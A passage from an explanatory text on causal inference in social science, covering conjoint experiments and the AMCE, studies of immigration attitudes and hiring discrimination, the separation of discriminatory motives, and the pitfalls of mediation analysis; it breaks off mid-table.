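The difference remained after controlling for economic incentives. East Germans were poorer on average and so had more to gain from redistribution, but their poverty was partly a result of communism. Controlling for such a consequence is legitimate here, provided that the researcher says which question the comparison answers. The controlled comparison estimates how communism affected preferences other than through people's finances, while the uncontrolled one estimates its total effect.

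The more serious objection is that the two populations were different to begin with. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, show that many social and economic statistics already differed across the later border before the war. The war and the occupying armies then affected the two sides differently. About a fifth of the population left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left differed from those who stayed.

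Departures from East Germany alone could make East and West Germans differ in their preferences. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of every 100 people on each side wanted extensive state provision in 1949 and nobody ever changed their mind. Twenty of every 100 East Germans then leave, and because people who dislike the new system are keenest to go, only 2 of those 20 want state provision. Among the 80 who remain, 38 still want it, which is 47.5 per cent. Support in the East has risen by 7.5 percentage points, although communism has not changed anyone's opinion.

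The stronger effect among older people does not rule this out. Comparing East Germans with West Germans of the same age accounts for the possibility that older people everywhere want more from the state. But older East Germans were adults before 1961 and could have left, so many of them had chosen to stay. Their views might therefore reflect that choice as well as their longer experience of communism.

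*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that East Germans still had stronger preferences for redistribution 27 years after reunification, and that the gap with West Germans was closing more and more slowly. Evidence from people born after reunification suggested that parents were passing their preferences on. If so, communism could affect people who never lived under it. But parents can also pass on regional attitudes that are older than communism, so the persistent difference fits Becker and colleagues' objection as well.

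Comparisons within East Germany avoid part of the problem. Marginal Revolution's *Communism still matters liberty still matters* (2020) quotes a study by Christine Laudenbach, Ulrike Malmendier and Alexandra Niessen-Ruenzi of how East Germans invest their money. The effects of having lived under communism were reversed for people who had bad experiences of it, such as pollution, religious oppression or a lack of Western television. Differences between East and West before the war cannot explain why some East Germans reacted differently from others. But these experiences were not random. Religious people, for example, were more likely to suffer religious oppression and may have had different preferences anyway. Television is a better test, since reception depended largely on how far a home was from Western transmitters.

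Even if the division of Germany had been random, comparing East with West would show only the combined effect of everything that differed between the two systems. NBER's summary, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, reports two explanations that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln considered. Schools may have taught East Germans that the state should provide, or people may have become used to a large public sector. Almost every East German experienced both, so the comparison cannot separate them, just as a company cannot separate the effect of a voucher from that of the free sample it is printed on.

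## Experiments that vary one feature at a time

In a survey, a researcher can describe imaginary flats, candidates or applicants and combine their features freely. People choose between the descriptions, and their choices show which features mattered. No researcher could have varied conditions in East Germany this way, by giving some people communist schools and others only a large public sector.

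Many survey experiments have changed several features at once. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, describe a study in which people read a news article about either a Russian or a Mexican immigrant. The researchers changed the man's face, name and country of origin together, so any of the three could have caused a difference in readers' reactions, as could something readers assumed about his education or religion.

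### Building the experiment

A factorial experiment varies two or more features and assigns people at random to the combinations. In the coffee company's test, for example, people got a voucher, a sample, both or neither. A conjoint experiment applies the same idea to many features, usually by asking people to choose between short descriptions of the options, called profiles. Marketing researchers introduced it in the early 1970s to find out which products customers would prefer.

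Suppose a researcher wants to know what tenants value in a flat. She lists the features and the values each can take: bright or dim, large or small, a short or a long walk to work. A computer creates imaginary flats by choosing each feature's value at random, as if tossing a separate coin for each. Each tenant sees two of these flats side by side and picks one, then repeats this with new pairs, perhaps five or ten times in all. The researcher then works out what share of the bright flats tenants chose and subtracts the share of the dim flats they chose.

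Drawing each feature separately matters because features are correlated in the real world. In this invented example, tenants care only about size, and choose 60 per cent of the large flats they see and 40 per cent of the small ones.

| | Large flats in real listings | Chosen | Large flats after separate draws | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright flats | 80% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| Dim flats | 20% | 44% | 50% | 50% |

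Light seems to be worth 12 percentage points in real listings, although nobody cares about it. Drawing each feature separately removes this false effect by making large flats equally common among bright and dim ones. It also balances every other feature on the list and the rival flat on the screen. The researcher therefore has nothing to control for and avoids the problem that badly measured hardship caused in the regressions on voting.

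### The average marginal component effect

The difference between the two shares estimates what Hainmueller and colleagues call the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one of its features changes from one value to another. In symbols:

AMCE = E[ *Y*ᵢ(*t*₁, *r*, *o*) − *Y*ᵢ(*t*₀, *r*, *o*) ]

*Y*ᵢ(*t*, *r*, *o*) equals 1 if person *i* would choose a profile with value *t* on the feature of interest and values *r* on its remaining features, over the rival profile *o*, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all people and all combinations of *r* and *o*, weighted by how often each combination occurs. For light, *t*₁ is bright and *t*₀ is dim. Because the computer draws the features at random, the difference between the two shares is an unbiased estimate of this average.

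The method needs surprisingly little data. In one of their experiments, 311 Americans chose between imaginary presidential candidates who varied in eight features, such as religion, age and income. The features can be combined into 186,624 candidates, of which the respondents rated only 3,466. That is far too few to compare particular candidates, but about half of those rated had served in the military, so the estimate for military service uses all 3,466. Being Mormon rather than having no religion reduced a candidate's chance of being chosen by 14 percentage points, give or take 6.

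The AMCE also requires no assumption about how people decide, which is useful because Morris and colleagues found that many people take shortcuts instead of weighing every feature. But the AMCE describes the group and, unlike weights estimated from one person's choices, provides little information about any individual.

It also averages over interactions, as the voucher's average effect did in the coffee example. A researcher can look for interactions by splitting the data, but the estimates are then less precise. Hainmueller and colleagues did this in an experiment on immigration. Being a doctor rather than a janitor helped an applicant with no plans to work by 22 points and an applicant with a job contract by 7. Each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

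The calculation assumes that people's earlier choices don't affect their later ones and that it doesn't matter which profile comes first. Researchers can check both assumptions. In the immigration experiment, the penalty for needing an interpreter stayed between 13 and 19 points over the five rounds of choices. It was 15 points for the first profile on the screen and 17 for the second.

### Which immigrants Americans would admit

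Hainmueller and Hopkins (2015), in *The Hidden American Immigration Consensus*, used this experiment to test explanations of why people oppose immigration. In the winter of 2011–12, 1,407 US citizens from a nationally representative panel each saw five pairs of imaginary applicants and chose one from each pair to admit. The applicants varied in nine features: gender, education, English skills, country of origin, profession, job experience, job plans, reason for applying and earlier trips to the United States.

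| Feature | Comparison | Change in chance of admission (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Job plans | No plans to look for work, rather than a contract with an employer | −26.9 |
| Education | College degree, rather than no formal education | +19.5 |
| Profession | Doctor, rather than janitor | +18.5 |
| English | Needs an interpreter, rather than fluent | −16.2 |
| Country of origin | Iraq, rather than Germany | −14.5 |
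| Earlier trips | Once without authorisation, rather than never | −10.8 |

Each effect in the table depends on the values being compared, so the table is only a rough ranking of the features by importance. The effect of education, for example, compares no formal education with a college degree, and comparing high school with a two-year college would have given a smaller figure.

One explanation of opposition to immigration is that people fear competition for their jobs. If that were right, college graduates should be less welcoming to educated applicants, who might compete with them. But respondents with and without a college education both preferred educated applicants. Respondents were also no less likely to choose someone from their own profession, and their answers were similar whether or not their industry employed many immigrants. This is good evidence that personal competition did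 not drive their choices. It does not rule out that a worker would object if her employer replaced her with an immigrant, because nobody's job was at stake in the experiment.

A second explanation, cultural prejudice, predicts large penalties for applicants from culturally distant countries, especially among ethnocentric respondents, who feel much more warmly towards their own ethnic group than towards others. The evidence was mixed. Respondents treated Mexican applicants much like German or Polish ones, but penalised Iraqi, Somali, Sudanese and Chinese applicants. The gap between German and Iraqi applicants was 17 points among the more ethnocentric half of respondents and 12 among the rest. The penalty for poor English is hard to classify, because English is both a cultural marker and a skill that employers want.

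Hainmueller and Hopkins think two other explanations fit better. Respondents may have considered what an applicant would contribute to the country as a whole, or whether the applicant would respect American norms such as working and obeying the law. An applicant with no plans to work would rate poorly under both explanations, so the experiment cannot separate them. The researchers suggest adding a feature that matters under only one, such as support for the Los Angeles Dodgers baseball team, which shows attachment to America but has no economic value.

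The "consensus" of the title refers to how similar the answers were across groups. For example, being from Iraq lowered an applicant's chance of being chosen by about 11 percentage points among both Republicans and Democrats. Hispanic respondents were a possible exception. Unauthorised entry lowered an applicant's chance by only 1.6 points among them, compared with 11.9 among other respondents, but there were only 152 Hispanic respondents. The agreement is only about which immigrants to admit, not how many. Each choice required respondents to accept one applicant and reject the other, so people who wanted no immigration and people who wanted a great deal could give the same answers. The finding is therefore compatible with fierce disagreement about policy, and Baum, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *American Immigration Attitudes*, describe immigration as one of the most polarising issues in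 American politics. The experiment is about 15 years old, so it cannot show whether the agreement has lasted.

Hainmueller and Hopkins also asked a separate group of online participants to explain each choice in their own words, and the explanations closely matched the experimental results. This supports the view that people can report how they weighed features they were shown. But the match is between group averages, so it does not show that individuals explained their own choices correctly.

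### Survey choices and real votes

People choosing between imaginary immigrants may choose differently than they would if their choices had consequences. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and accepted or rejected the person by secret ballot. To check whether survey choices match real ones, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared these votes with the answers of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities, whom they surveyed in 2014.

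The survey described imaginary applicants using the features in the leaflets: sex, origin, age, education, years in Switzerland, command of German and integration. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of five formats and analysed the answers of people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. In the real votes, origin had by far the largest effect. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands.

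The table compares the survey with the votes on 21 effects, such as the effect of being Turkish rather than Dutch. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Survey format | Average gap | Largest gap | Respondents who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants side by side in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants, each described in a paragraph | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
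| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 | |
| Same format, students and staff of a Zurich university | 7 | 28 | |

The average gap is a lenient measure, because most of the real effects were close to zero and a survey that found no effects would still have a small gap. The single paragraph had an average gap of only 4 points, but it did not detect the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants, the most important feature of the votes. The side-by-side table reproduced that penalty almost exactly, which is much stronger evidence for it than a small average gap.

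The single paragraph did surprisingly badly, given that it looked most like the leaflets. Hainmueller and colleagues think respondents paid less attention to it, and many accepted everyone. These answers shrink every measured effect. If 70 per cent of respondents accept all applicants and the rest penalise Turkish applicants by 40 points, the survey will show a penalty of only 12 points. Some respondents may sincerely have wanted to accept everyone, but they were assigned to formats at random, so differences in sincere opinion are unlikely to explain why the share who accepted everyone was 72 per cent in one format and 56 per cent in another.

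The university sample showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. A convenience sample can therefore produce a precise estimate that doesn't apply to the population being studied.

Even the best format implied that voters would reject 21 per cent of applicants, when they had actually rejected 37 per cent. Respondents may have wanted to seem generous, or opinion may have changed in the intervening decade, although other surveys suggest that it was fairly stable. The comparison therefore supports using conjoint experiments to find out which features influence choices, but not to predict how often people will say yes. It also covers only one kind of decision, in which voters had little information beyond a short list of features, making it more like a survey than choosing a partner or a president is.

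### When the average points away from the majority

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that a feature can have a positive average marginal component effect (AMCE) when most people prefer the alternative, even if every respondent chooses rationally. They object that political scientists often read a positive AMCE as a sign that most people prefer the feature.

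For example, in an invented town with five voters, each candidate for mayor is either for or against a bypass and either experienced or inexperienced. Voters 1, 2 and 3 care mainly about experience, but between two equally experienced candidates they prefer the one who is for the bypass. Voters 4 and 5 want the candidate who is against the bypass, and consider experience only when the candidates agree on the bypass. The experiment draws all four kinds of candidate equally often, and a voter who sees two identical candidates picks one at random.

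| Voters | Chance of choosing a candidate who is for the bypass | Chance of choosing one who is against | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 62.5% | 37.5% | +25 |
| 4 and 5 | 25% | 75% | −50 |
| Average of all five | 47.5% | 52.5% | −5 |

Three of the five voters favour the bypass, but its AMCE is −5 points. The average reflects both how many voters are on each side and how strongly they feel, so the two strong opponents outweigh the three mild supporters.

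Defenders of the AMCE accept this arithmetic but regard it as an advantage. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if everything else were equal, but hardly any would change their vote over it. Counting how many voters prefer each option would make handedness look decisive, whereas its AMCE would be close to zero. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so a feature affects votes only if people care enough about it to overlook the other differences. The AMCE measures this as the feature's average effect on a candidate's vote share in elections like those in the experiment.

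The reply is convincing for vote shares, but not for the chance of winning. In the invented town, a candidate who supports the bypass beats an opponent who is against it by 3–2 if the opponent is equally or less experienced, and loses 5–0 only if the opponent is more experienced. If both positions and levels of experience are equally common, and a coin toss decides contests between identical candidates, supporting the bypass raises the candidate's chance of winning from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent but lowers the expected share of the vote, so a campaign manager who wanted to win should ignore the sign of the AMCE.

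Researchers can estimate chances of winning from conjoint data, but they need a statistical model of how people choose, which the AMCE doesn't require. Estimating how many people prefer a feature is even harder because each person makes too few choices. To find out how many of the town's voters want the bypass, it would be better to ask them directly or have them choose between two profiles that differ only on the bypass.

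### Combinations that rarely occur

Drawing each feature separately can produce strange profiles, such as a research scientist who never went to school. Respondents may then stop taking the survey seriously, or react to the oddity instead of the features. The AMCE also depends on how often each combination appears, so an experiment that shows all combinations equally often gives those that are rare in real life as much weight as common ones.

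Hainmueller and colleagues recommend excluding only the combinations that make no sense. In the immigration experiment, applicants could be doctors, research scientists, financial analysts or computer programmers only if they had at least two years of college, and could be fleeing persecution only if they came from Iraq, Sudan or Somalia. The effect of having a degree rather than no schooling is therefore an average over the other professions, because the experiment included no unschooled applicants in these four.

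Combinations that are merely unusual, such as a woman who works in construction, are worth keeping because gender and occupation go together in real life, and researchers can separate their effects only by breaking that link. To see whether such profiles distorted the answers, Hainmueller and colleagues compared respondents who happened to see few, some or many of them, and found similar results in all three groups. This is reassuring, although they admit that their list of unusual profiles was somewhat arbitrary. Researchers can also weight the profiles to match real applicants or candidates. They then measure what matters among the options people actually face, rather than what would matter in general.

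### What respondents assume about missing features

Drawing features at random removes the links between those shown on the screen, but respondents can still use them to guess at features that are not shown. Suppose, with invented figures, that respondents have no feelings about two countries, A and B, and care only about whether an applicant will earn a good salary, which the profile does not mention. They assume that 80 per cent of applicants from A and 50 per cent of those from B will earn one, and a good salary raises an applicant's chance of admission by 20 percentage points. Applicants from A will then do better by 30 per cent of 20, or 6 percentage points. The experiment correctly shows that naming the country changed people's choices, but it would be wrong to conclude that they liked one country more.

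In 2018, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey introduced the term "information equivalence" for the condition that fails here. It holds when changing one feature of a description does not change what people believe about the features it leaves out. In one of their examples, telling people that an imaginary country is a democracy also changes where in the world they think it is. A larger sample does not fix this, because everyone who reads "democracy" may make the same assumption.

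People who know only that an applicant is Mexican might guess that he entered the country illegally. Researchers can try to prevent such guesses by stating more of the applicant's features. Hainmueller and Hopkins listed education, English ability and earlier trips, which may explain why they found no particular penalty for Mexicans. However, Dafoe and colleagues found that adding details corrected beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. Consumer research also suggests that people make worse decisions once a choice involves more than about ten features.

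The profiles in Hainmueller and Hopkins's experiment varied nine features but did not mention politics. Okura argues in *Red and Blue Immigrants* that Americans' attitudes toward immigrants depend on whether they expect newcomers to share their politics, and finds that they see immigrants as future Democrats who are culturally right-wing and economically left-wing. A respondent who preferred a German doctor to an Iraqi waiter could have chosen by guessing how each would vote.

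Whether people's guesses about missing information matter depends on the question. A party that wants to know how a candidate's profession will affect its vote can include them, because real voters will guess too, but a researcher who wants to know whether people dislike an origin for its own sake has to separate the dislike from the guesses. The Swiss comparison does not solve this problem, because the voters and the survey respondents read the same features and could have made the same assumptions about the rest. Both groups penalised Turkish applicants, but the results do not show whether the reason was hostility to Turks or a belief about something the leaflet left out, such as religion.

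## Finding the motive behind an effect

Randomised experiments, like the one on Swiss citizenship, can show that a feature changes people's choices without showing why. This problem has come up repeatedly in studies of hiring.

### The same application under different names

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker CVs. The researchers randomly gave one CV in each pair a name common among African Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of the others. At those rates, an applicant with an African-American name must answer about 15 advertisements to get one call, and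 an applicant with a white-sounding name about 10.

Kline, Rose and Walters began a much larger experiment in 2019, sending 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies (*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, 2022). Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 per cent of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0 per cent of those with distinctively Black names. This gap is smaller than the one in 2004, but the study covered only very large companies, so it does not show that discrimination has declined. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

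A name can suggest more than race, which would be another failure of information equivalence. Employers might have thought that Lakisha came from a poorer family than Emily. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with birth records, which show how educated the mothers of children with each name were. If employers were reacting to social class, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks, but within each race and sex they received, if anything, fewer. This is a weak test because each group had only nine names, but Kline and colleagues also found no detectable differences between first names of the same race and sex.

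These experiments are good evidence that perceived race affects employers' decisions. Kline and colleagues say they measure unequal treatment "however motivated". That is enough for many legal purposes, because American law forbids unequal treatment whether it comes from dislike or from beliefs about productivity. The motive matters more for changing employers' behaviour. Accurate information about applicants might help if employers hold mistaken beliefs, but not if they simply dislike a group.

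### Three motives that produce the same gap

Economists usually separate two motives for discrimination. An employer with a taste for discrimination dislikes dealing with members of a group and is willing to lose money to avoid them. An employer who practises statistical discrimination may have no such dislike, but believes that members of the group are less productive on average and uses this belief to judge individuals. That belief can be accurate or mistaken, so discrimination has at least three possible explanations: dislike, an accurate belief or a mistaken one.

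Suppose an employer tests applicants from two groups, A and B. She estimates each applicant's ability by averaging their test score with what she believes is their group's average ability, and hires anyone whose estimate reaches her threshold. For group A, the threshold is 60 and she believes the average is 50, so an applicant needs a score of at least 70, because (70 + 50) / 2 = 60. The table shows three employers who treat group A this way but have different motives for treating group B differently. The figures are invented.

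| Motive | Threshold for group B | Believed average of group B | True average of group B | Score an applicant from B needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 63 | 50 | 50 | 76 |
| Accurate belief | 60 | 44 | 44 | 76 |
| Mistaken belief | 60 | 44 | 50 | 76 |

All three employers would hire someone from group A with a score of 73 and reject someone from group B with the same score. An experiment with invented applicants would find the same gap in each case. A mix of motives can produce the same gap. An employer who has a threshold of 61.5 for group B and believes the group's average is 47 also requires a score of 76 from its members.

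Researchers have often tried to identify the motive by comparing employers' decisions with the true productivity of each group. If group B is less productive, they attribute the gap in decisions to accurate beliefs, and otherwise to dislike. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that this works only if employers' beliefs are accurate. In the table, researchers using this comparison would correctly rule out accurate beliefs for the first and last employers, but they would wrongly conclude that the last one dislikes group B.

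Economists who study discrimination often assume that the beliefs behind it are accurate. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 studies of discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Forty-nine tried to separate dislike from beliefs, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were mistaken.

### Asking employers what they believe

Bohren and colleagues ran an online hiring experiment in which 589 people in the United States and India answered 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers and each saw 20 worker profiles, which gave nationality, sex, age and details such as a favourite film, but not the worker's score. The employers stated the most they would pay to hire each worker, knowing that they would earn one cent for each of the worker's correct answers. An employer who cared only about money should offer more to groups that she expected to score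 higher.

| | Gap in offers (cents) | True gap in scores | Gap in scores that employers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian workers compared with American workers | +2.14 | −0.65 | +2.72 |
| Men compared with women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 |

Employers offered Indian workers more than Americans and said they expected them to answer 2.72 more questions correctly, which is more than enough to explain the gap in offers. Indian workers had actually scored slightly lower, though the difference could be due to chance. The usual assumption that employers' beliefs are accurate would therefore have led to the conclusion that they were prejudiced against Americans. The same assumption would suggest a prejudice against men worth 2.27 cents, because men scored 3.32 points higher than women but received offers only 1.05 cents higher. However, employers had underestimated the difference in scores, and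 accounting for this leaves only 0.84 cents unexplained.

This is good evidence that the usual method can identify the wrong motive. It is weaker evidence about each employer's motive, because employers' beliefs about a group correlated only 0.10 to 0.15 with their offers to its members. The employers also stated their beliefs after making their offers, so they may have chosen beliefs that justified those offers. Bohren and colleagues offered half of them large rewards for accuracy, which barely changed the answers. That makes deliberate misreporting unlikely, but an employer who sincerely believed her own justification would give the same answer with or without a reward.

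### Giving employers information

Bohren and colleagues also told the employers the true average score of each group and asked them to make offers to ten more workers. The advantage of Indian workers fell by half, from 2.14 to 1.07 cents. The advantage of men grew from 1.05 to 1.69 cents, because employers learned that the gap in scores was larger than they had thought. Correcting mistaken beliefs can therefore reduce or increase unequal treatment.

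The researchers suggest that this method can also separate honest mistakes from beliefs that cover for dislike. Someone who is merely misinformed should change her offers when she learns the facts, but someone who thinks badly of a group because she dislikes it probably will not. A change in offers is therefore fairly good evidence that mistaken beliefs contributed to the gap. A lack of change is harder to interpret, because people may ignore information that they distrust or do not understand. Half of the Indian workers' advantage remained, but the researchers did not ask employers for their beliefs again, so they could not tell how many had accepted the figures.

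Another method is to give employers more evidence about each individual. In the invented example, suppose applicants take four tests instead of one, and the employer gives each test as much weight as the group average. Applicants from group A need an average score of 62.5. Applicants from group B need 66.25 if the employer dislikes them and 64 if she believes their average ability is lower. The original gap of 6 points shrinks to 3.75 under dislike and 1.5 under belief. With many more tests, it would approach 3 under dislike and 0 under belief. This shows how much of the gap comes from dislike, but not whether the beliefs are accurate.

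The method requires more evidence of the same kind, such as further scores on the same test. If the researcher adds a different kind, such as a university degree, employers may think it means more for one group than for the other, which makes CV experiments hard to interpret. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a stronger CV raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for African-American names. If employers had been using race to guess at missing skills, better credentials should have helped African Americans more. Dislike does not easily explain the result either, since an employer loses more by rejecting a stronger applicant. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that some employers may stop reading when they see an African-American name, in which case credentials make no difference.

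Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, found that the effect of credentials may depend on the job. In 2016 and 2017 they sent 36,880 applications from invented graduates. The callback rate for Black men was 5.1 percentage points lower than for white men in management jobs, but 1.7 points lower in office and administrative jobs. Two randomly assigned credentials, a sales internship and a combination of programming and data-analysis skills, narrowed the callback gap between white men and everyone else by about 4 points in jobs where employers could rely on checkable criteria, but not in jobs that required more subjective judgement.

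Braun and colleagues think employers judge minority applicants less accurately when they have to rely on impressions. Their results fit this explanation, but they randomized only the credentials, not the jobs. Management jobs differ from office jobs in many ways, including the amount of contact with clients, whose prejudices an employer may be trying to satisfy. The researchers accept that comparing jobs shows where discrimination is concentrated but not why.

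### Splitting an effect into paths

Psychologists and political scientists often look for a motive by measuring it. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) gives the example of a 2008 experiment by Ted Brader and colleagues, in which people read a news story about an immigrant. The researchers randomly varied whether the story showed a Latino or a white man and whether its tone was negative. Readers then reported how anxious they felt and whether they thought the country should admit fewer immigrants. Those who read the negative story about the Latino man were the most anxious and the most opposed to immigration. Brader and colleagues suspected that anxiety was a mediator, a factor through which the story produced its effect.

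The usual way to test this is mediation analysis, which uses two regressions:

anxiety = *i* + *a* × story + error

opposition = *j* + *d* × story + *b* × anxiety + error

Here, story is 1 for people who read the negative story about the Latino man and 0 for those who read a comparison story. The coefficient *a* is the effect of the story on anxiety, and *b* is the difference in opposition between people who read the same story but differ by one point in anxiety. The product *a* × *b* is supposed to be the indirect effect, which passes through anxiety, and *d* is the direct effect, which includes every other path. Together they make up the total effect:

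total effect = *d* + *a* × *b*

In the following invented results, half the readers are relaxed and half are wary, but the researcher does not know who is which.

| Reader | Story | Anxiety | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Comparison | 0 | 2.0 |
| Wary | Comparison | 2 | 2.6 |
| Relaxed | Latino man | 1 | 2.5 |
| Wary | Latino man | 3 | 3.1 |

On average, the story about the Latino man raises anxiety from 1 to 2, so *a* is 1. It also raises average opposition from 2.3 to 2.8, a total effect of 0.5. Among people who read the same story, those who are 2 points more anxious are 0.6 points more opposed, so *b* is 0.3. The indirect effect is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, which leaves a direct effect of 0.2. The researcher would conclude that 60 per cent of the story's effect came from making people anxious.

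The same figures would appear if anxiety had no effect on opposition. For example, the story might directly add 0.5 points to everyone's opposition, and being wary might add another 0.6. Wary people also feel more anxious whatever they read, so anxiety and opposition would be correlated. The true indirect effect would then be zero, although the regressions estimate it at 0.3.

Randomising the story does not prevent this mistake. It puts about equal numbers of wary people in both groups, so the researcher can trust the estimates of the story's effects on anxiety and on opposition. But the researcher did not randomise anxiety, which also depended on each reader's temperament, so the estimate of *b* compares different kinds of people, as the regressions on status threat and voting did.

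Other mediators can cause the same problem. The story might also make people angry, and if angry people tend to be anxious too, the regression will attribute some of anger's effect to anxiety. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that this bias affects virtually every published mediation analysis.

Mediation analysis can also miss a real path. *Topics III*, a set of teaching materials, simulates a case in which the whole effect passes through the mediator but the regression gives the mediator a coefficient of zero. For example, a lively advertisement might excite half of its viewers, who buy when excited, and calm the other half, who buy when calm. The advertisement makes everyone buy by changing their mood, but its average effect on excitement is zero, and so is the average effect of excitement on buying. Mediation analysis multiplies these two averages, so its estimate of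 the effect through excitement is zero.

### The assumption behind the analysis

To say exactly what the analysis needs, Imai and colleagues define the indirect effect for one person as

*Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0))

*M*(1) is the anxiety the person would feel after the story about the Latino man, and *M*(0) is the anxiety she would feel after the comparison story. *Y*(1, *M*(0)) is therefore her opposition if she read about the Latino man but felt only as anxious as the comparison story would have made her. Holland's problem was that a researcher sees only one of a person's two potential outcomes, but in this experiment the researcher never sees *Y*(1, *M*(0)) for anybody.

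Researchers can fill the gap only with an assumption, which Kosuke Imai, Luke Keele and others formalised in 2010 as "sequential ignorability". First, people's assignment to a story must be unrelated to their potential responses, which randomisation ensures. Second, among people who read the same story and share the same measured background traits, the level of anxiety must be as good as random. The second condition fails if any unmeasured trait, such as wariness, affects both anxiety and opposition. It also fails if the story changes something else that affects both, such as anger, even when the researcher has measured it.

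Without the second part of the assumption, researchers can learn very little about the mediator from the experiment. Imai and colleagues show that when the mediator and the outcome can each take only two values, the data are always compatible with an indirect effect of zero, so researchers cannot tell whether the effect is positive or negative. Researchers who make the assumption can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to overturn their result, but readers still have to judge whether a trait that strong is likely.

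John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha doubted in 2010 that researchers could usually defend such assumptions. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* adds that statisticians have criticised the method for decades and that psychologists have largely ignored them. The criticism is persuasive for motives such as anxiety or dislike, because it is easy to think of traits that would affect both the motive and the choice. It shows that the regression gives much less support for a mediation result than the randomised experiment gives for the total effect, though a particular mediation result may still be true.

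### Changing the mediator as well

Researchers can try to control the mediator instead of only measuring it. In the parallel design, as Imai and colleagues call it, researchers randomly divide people between two experiments. One varies only the original cause and gives its total effect. The other varies the cause and also sets the mediator at random. The direct effect is the effect of the cause when the mediator stays fixed, and subtracting it from the total gives the indirect effect. The lively advertisement would have no effect on sales if everyone's mood were fixed, so the researcher would correctly conclude that its whole effect passes through mood.

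This subtraction works only if the cause and the mediator do not interact. Suppose employers in the maths experiment saw each worker's actual score, so their beliefs about Indians and Americans no longer affected their offers. Even if the gap in offers then disappeared, beliefs alone might not have produced it. Some employers might dislike a group but act on that dislike only when they can tell themselves that its members are less able. Showing them the scores removes this excuse, so the gap disappears even though dislike was a necessary part of its cause. The researcher would learn how much of the gap depended on uncertainty about scores, but not how much came from beliefs alone.

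The method also assumes that setting the mediator changes nothing else. An employer who expects a worker to score 36 may offer less than one who reads that the worker scored 36, because the expected score is uncertain and relying on it is a risk. Emotions are even harder to set. Researchers could play calming music to reduce readers' anxiety, but the music might also improve their mood and make them more generous towards immigrants.

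Imai and colleagues also describe a crossover design, in which each person takes part in two experiments. For example, an employer might see an application from an Indian worker, estimate his score and make an offer. She would then see a similar application from an American, with that estimate stated as his score. Any difference between her offers would be the direct effect of nationality. This design comes close to observing the missing outcome, but it assumes that the first offer does not influence the second. An employer who notices the similarity may want to appear consistent.

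When researchers cannot set the mediator exactly, they can use a milder encouragement. They might give a reassuring article to a randomly chosen group of readers, which makes many but not all of them less anxious. A mild encouragement is less likely to change other things, but researchers still have to assume that the article affects opposition only through anxiety and that it makes nobody more anxious. The result also applies only to the people whose anxiety the article changes, and researchers cannot identify who they are.

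*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis* recommends implicit mediation analysis instead. Researchers add or remove parts of the original cause and compare the effects of the different versions. For example, they could randomly assign people to the full story about the Latino man, the same story without a passage about crime, or the story without his photograph. If removing the passage halves the effect on opposition, then unless the difference is due to chance, the passage matters in that story. Researchers don't need a regression to separate anxiety from wariness, because every comparison is between randomly assigned groups.

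Inferring a motive from a passage's effect is less certain. A passage about crime may make readers anxious, but it may also make them angry or lead them to think that immigrants cost the taxpayer money, so the researcher has to assume that each part of the story acts mainly through one mediator. Testing several passages helps. Passages about crime and disease, for example, might both cause anxiety but have little else in common. If both increase opposition and a passage that only provokes anger does not, anxiety becomes a better explanation, although it is still inferred from the content of the passages.

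In all of these designs, researchers change a score, an article or a photograph, see what people choose, and infer the motive from an assumption about how the change affected those people. To check that assumption, they usually have to ask people how anxious they feel or what score they expect. Nisbett and Wilson objected to people's reports of what such feelings had caused, and these designs use random assignment to answer that question instead.

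## From the average person to one person

Random assignment can show that a name, a photograph or a sunny viewing changed a group's choices, but not whose choices it changed. Suppose that every tenant in three groups of ten could rate the same flat in both bright and dim light, and that bright light raised the average rating by 1 point in each group.

| Group | Effect of bright light on each tenant's rating | Average effect |
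|---|---|---|
| Everyone shifts slightly | +1 for all ten | +1 |
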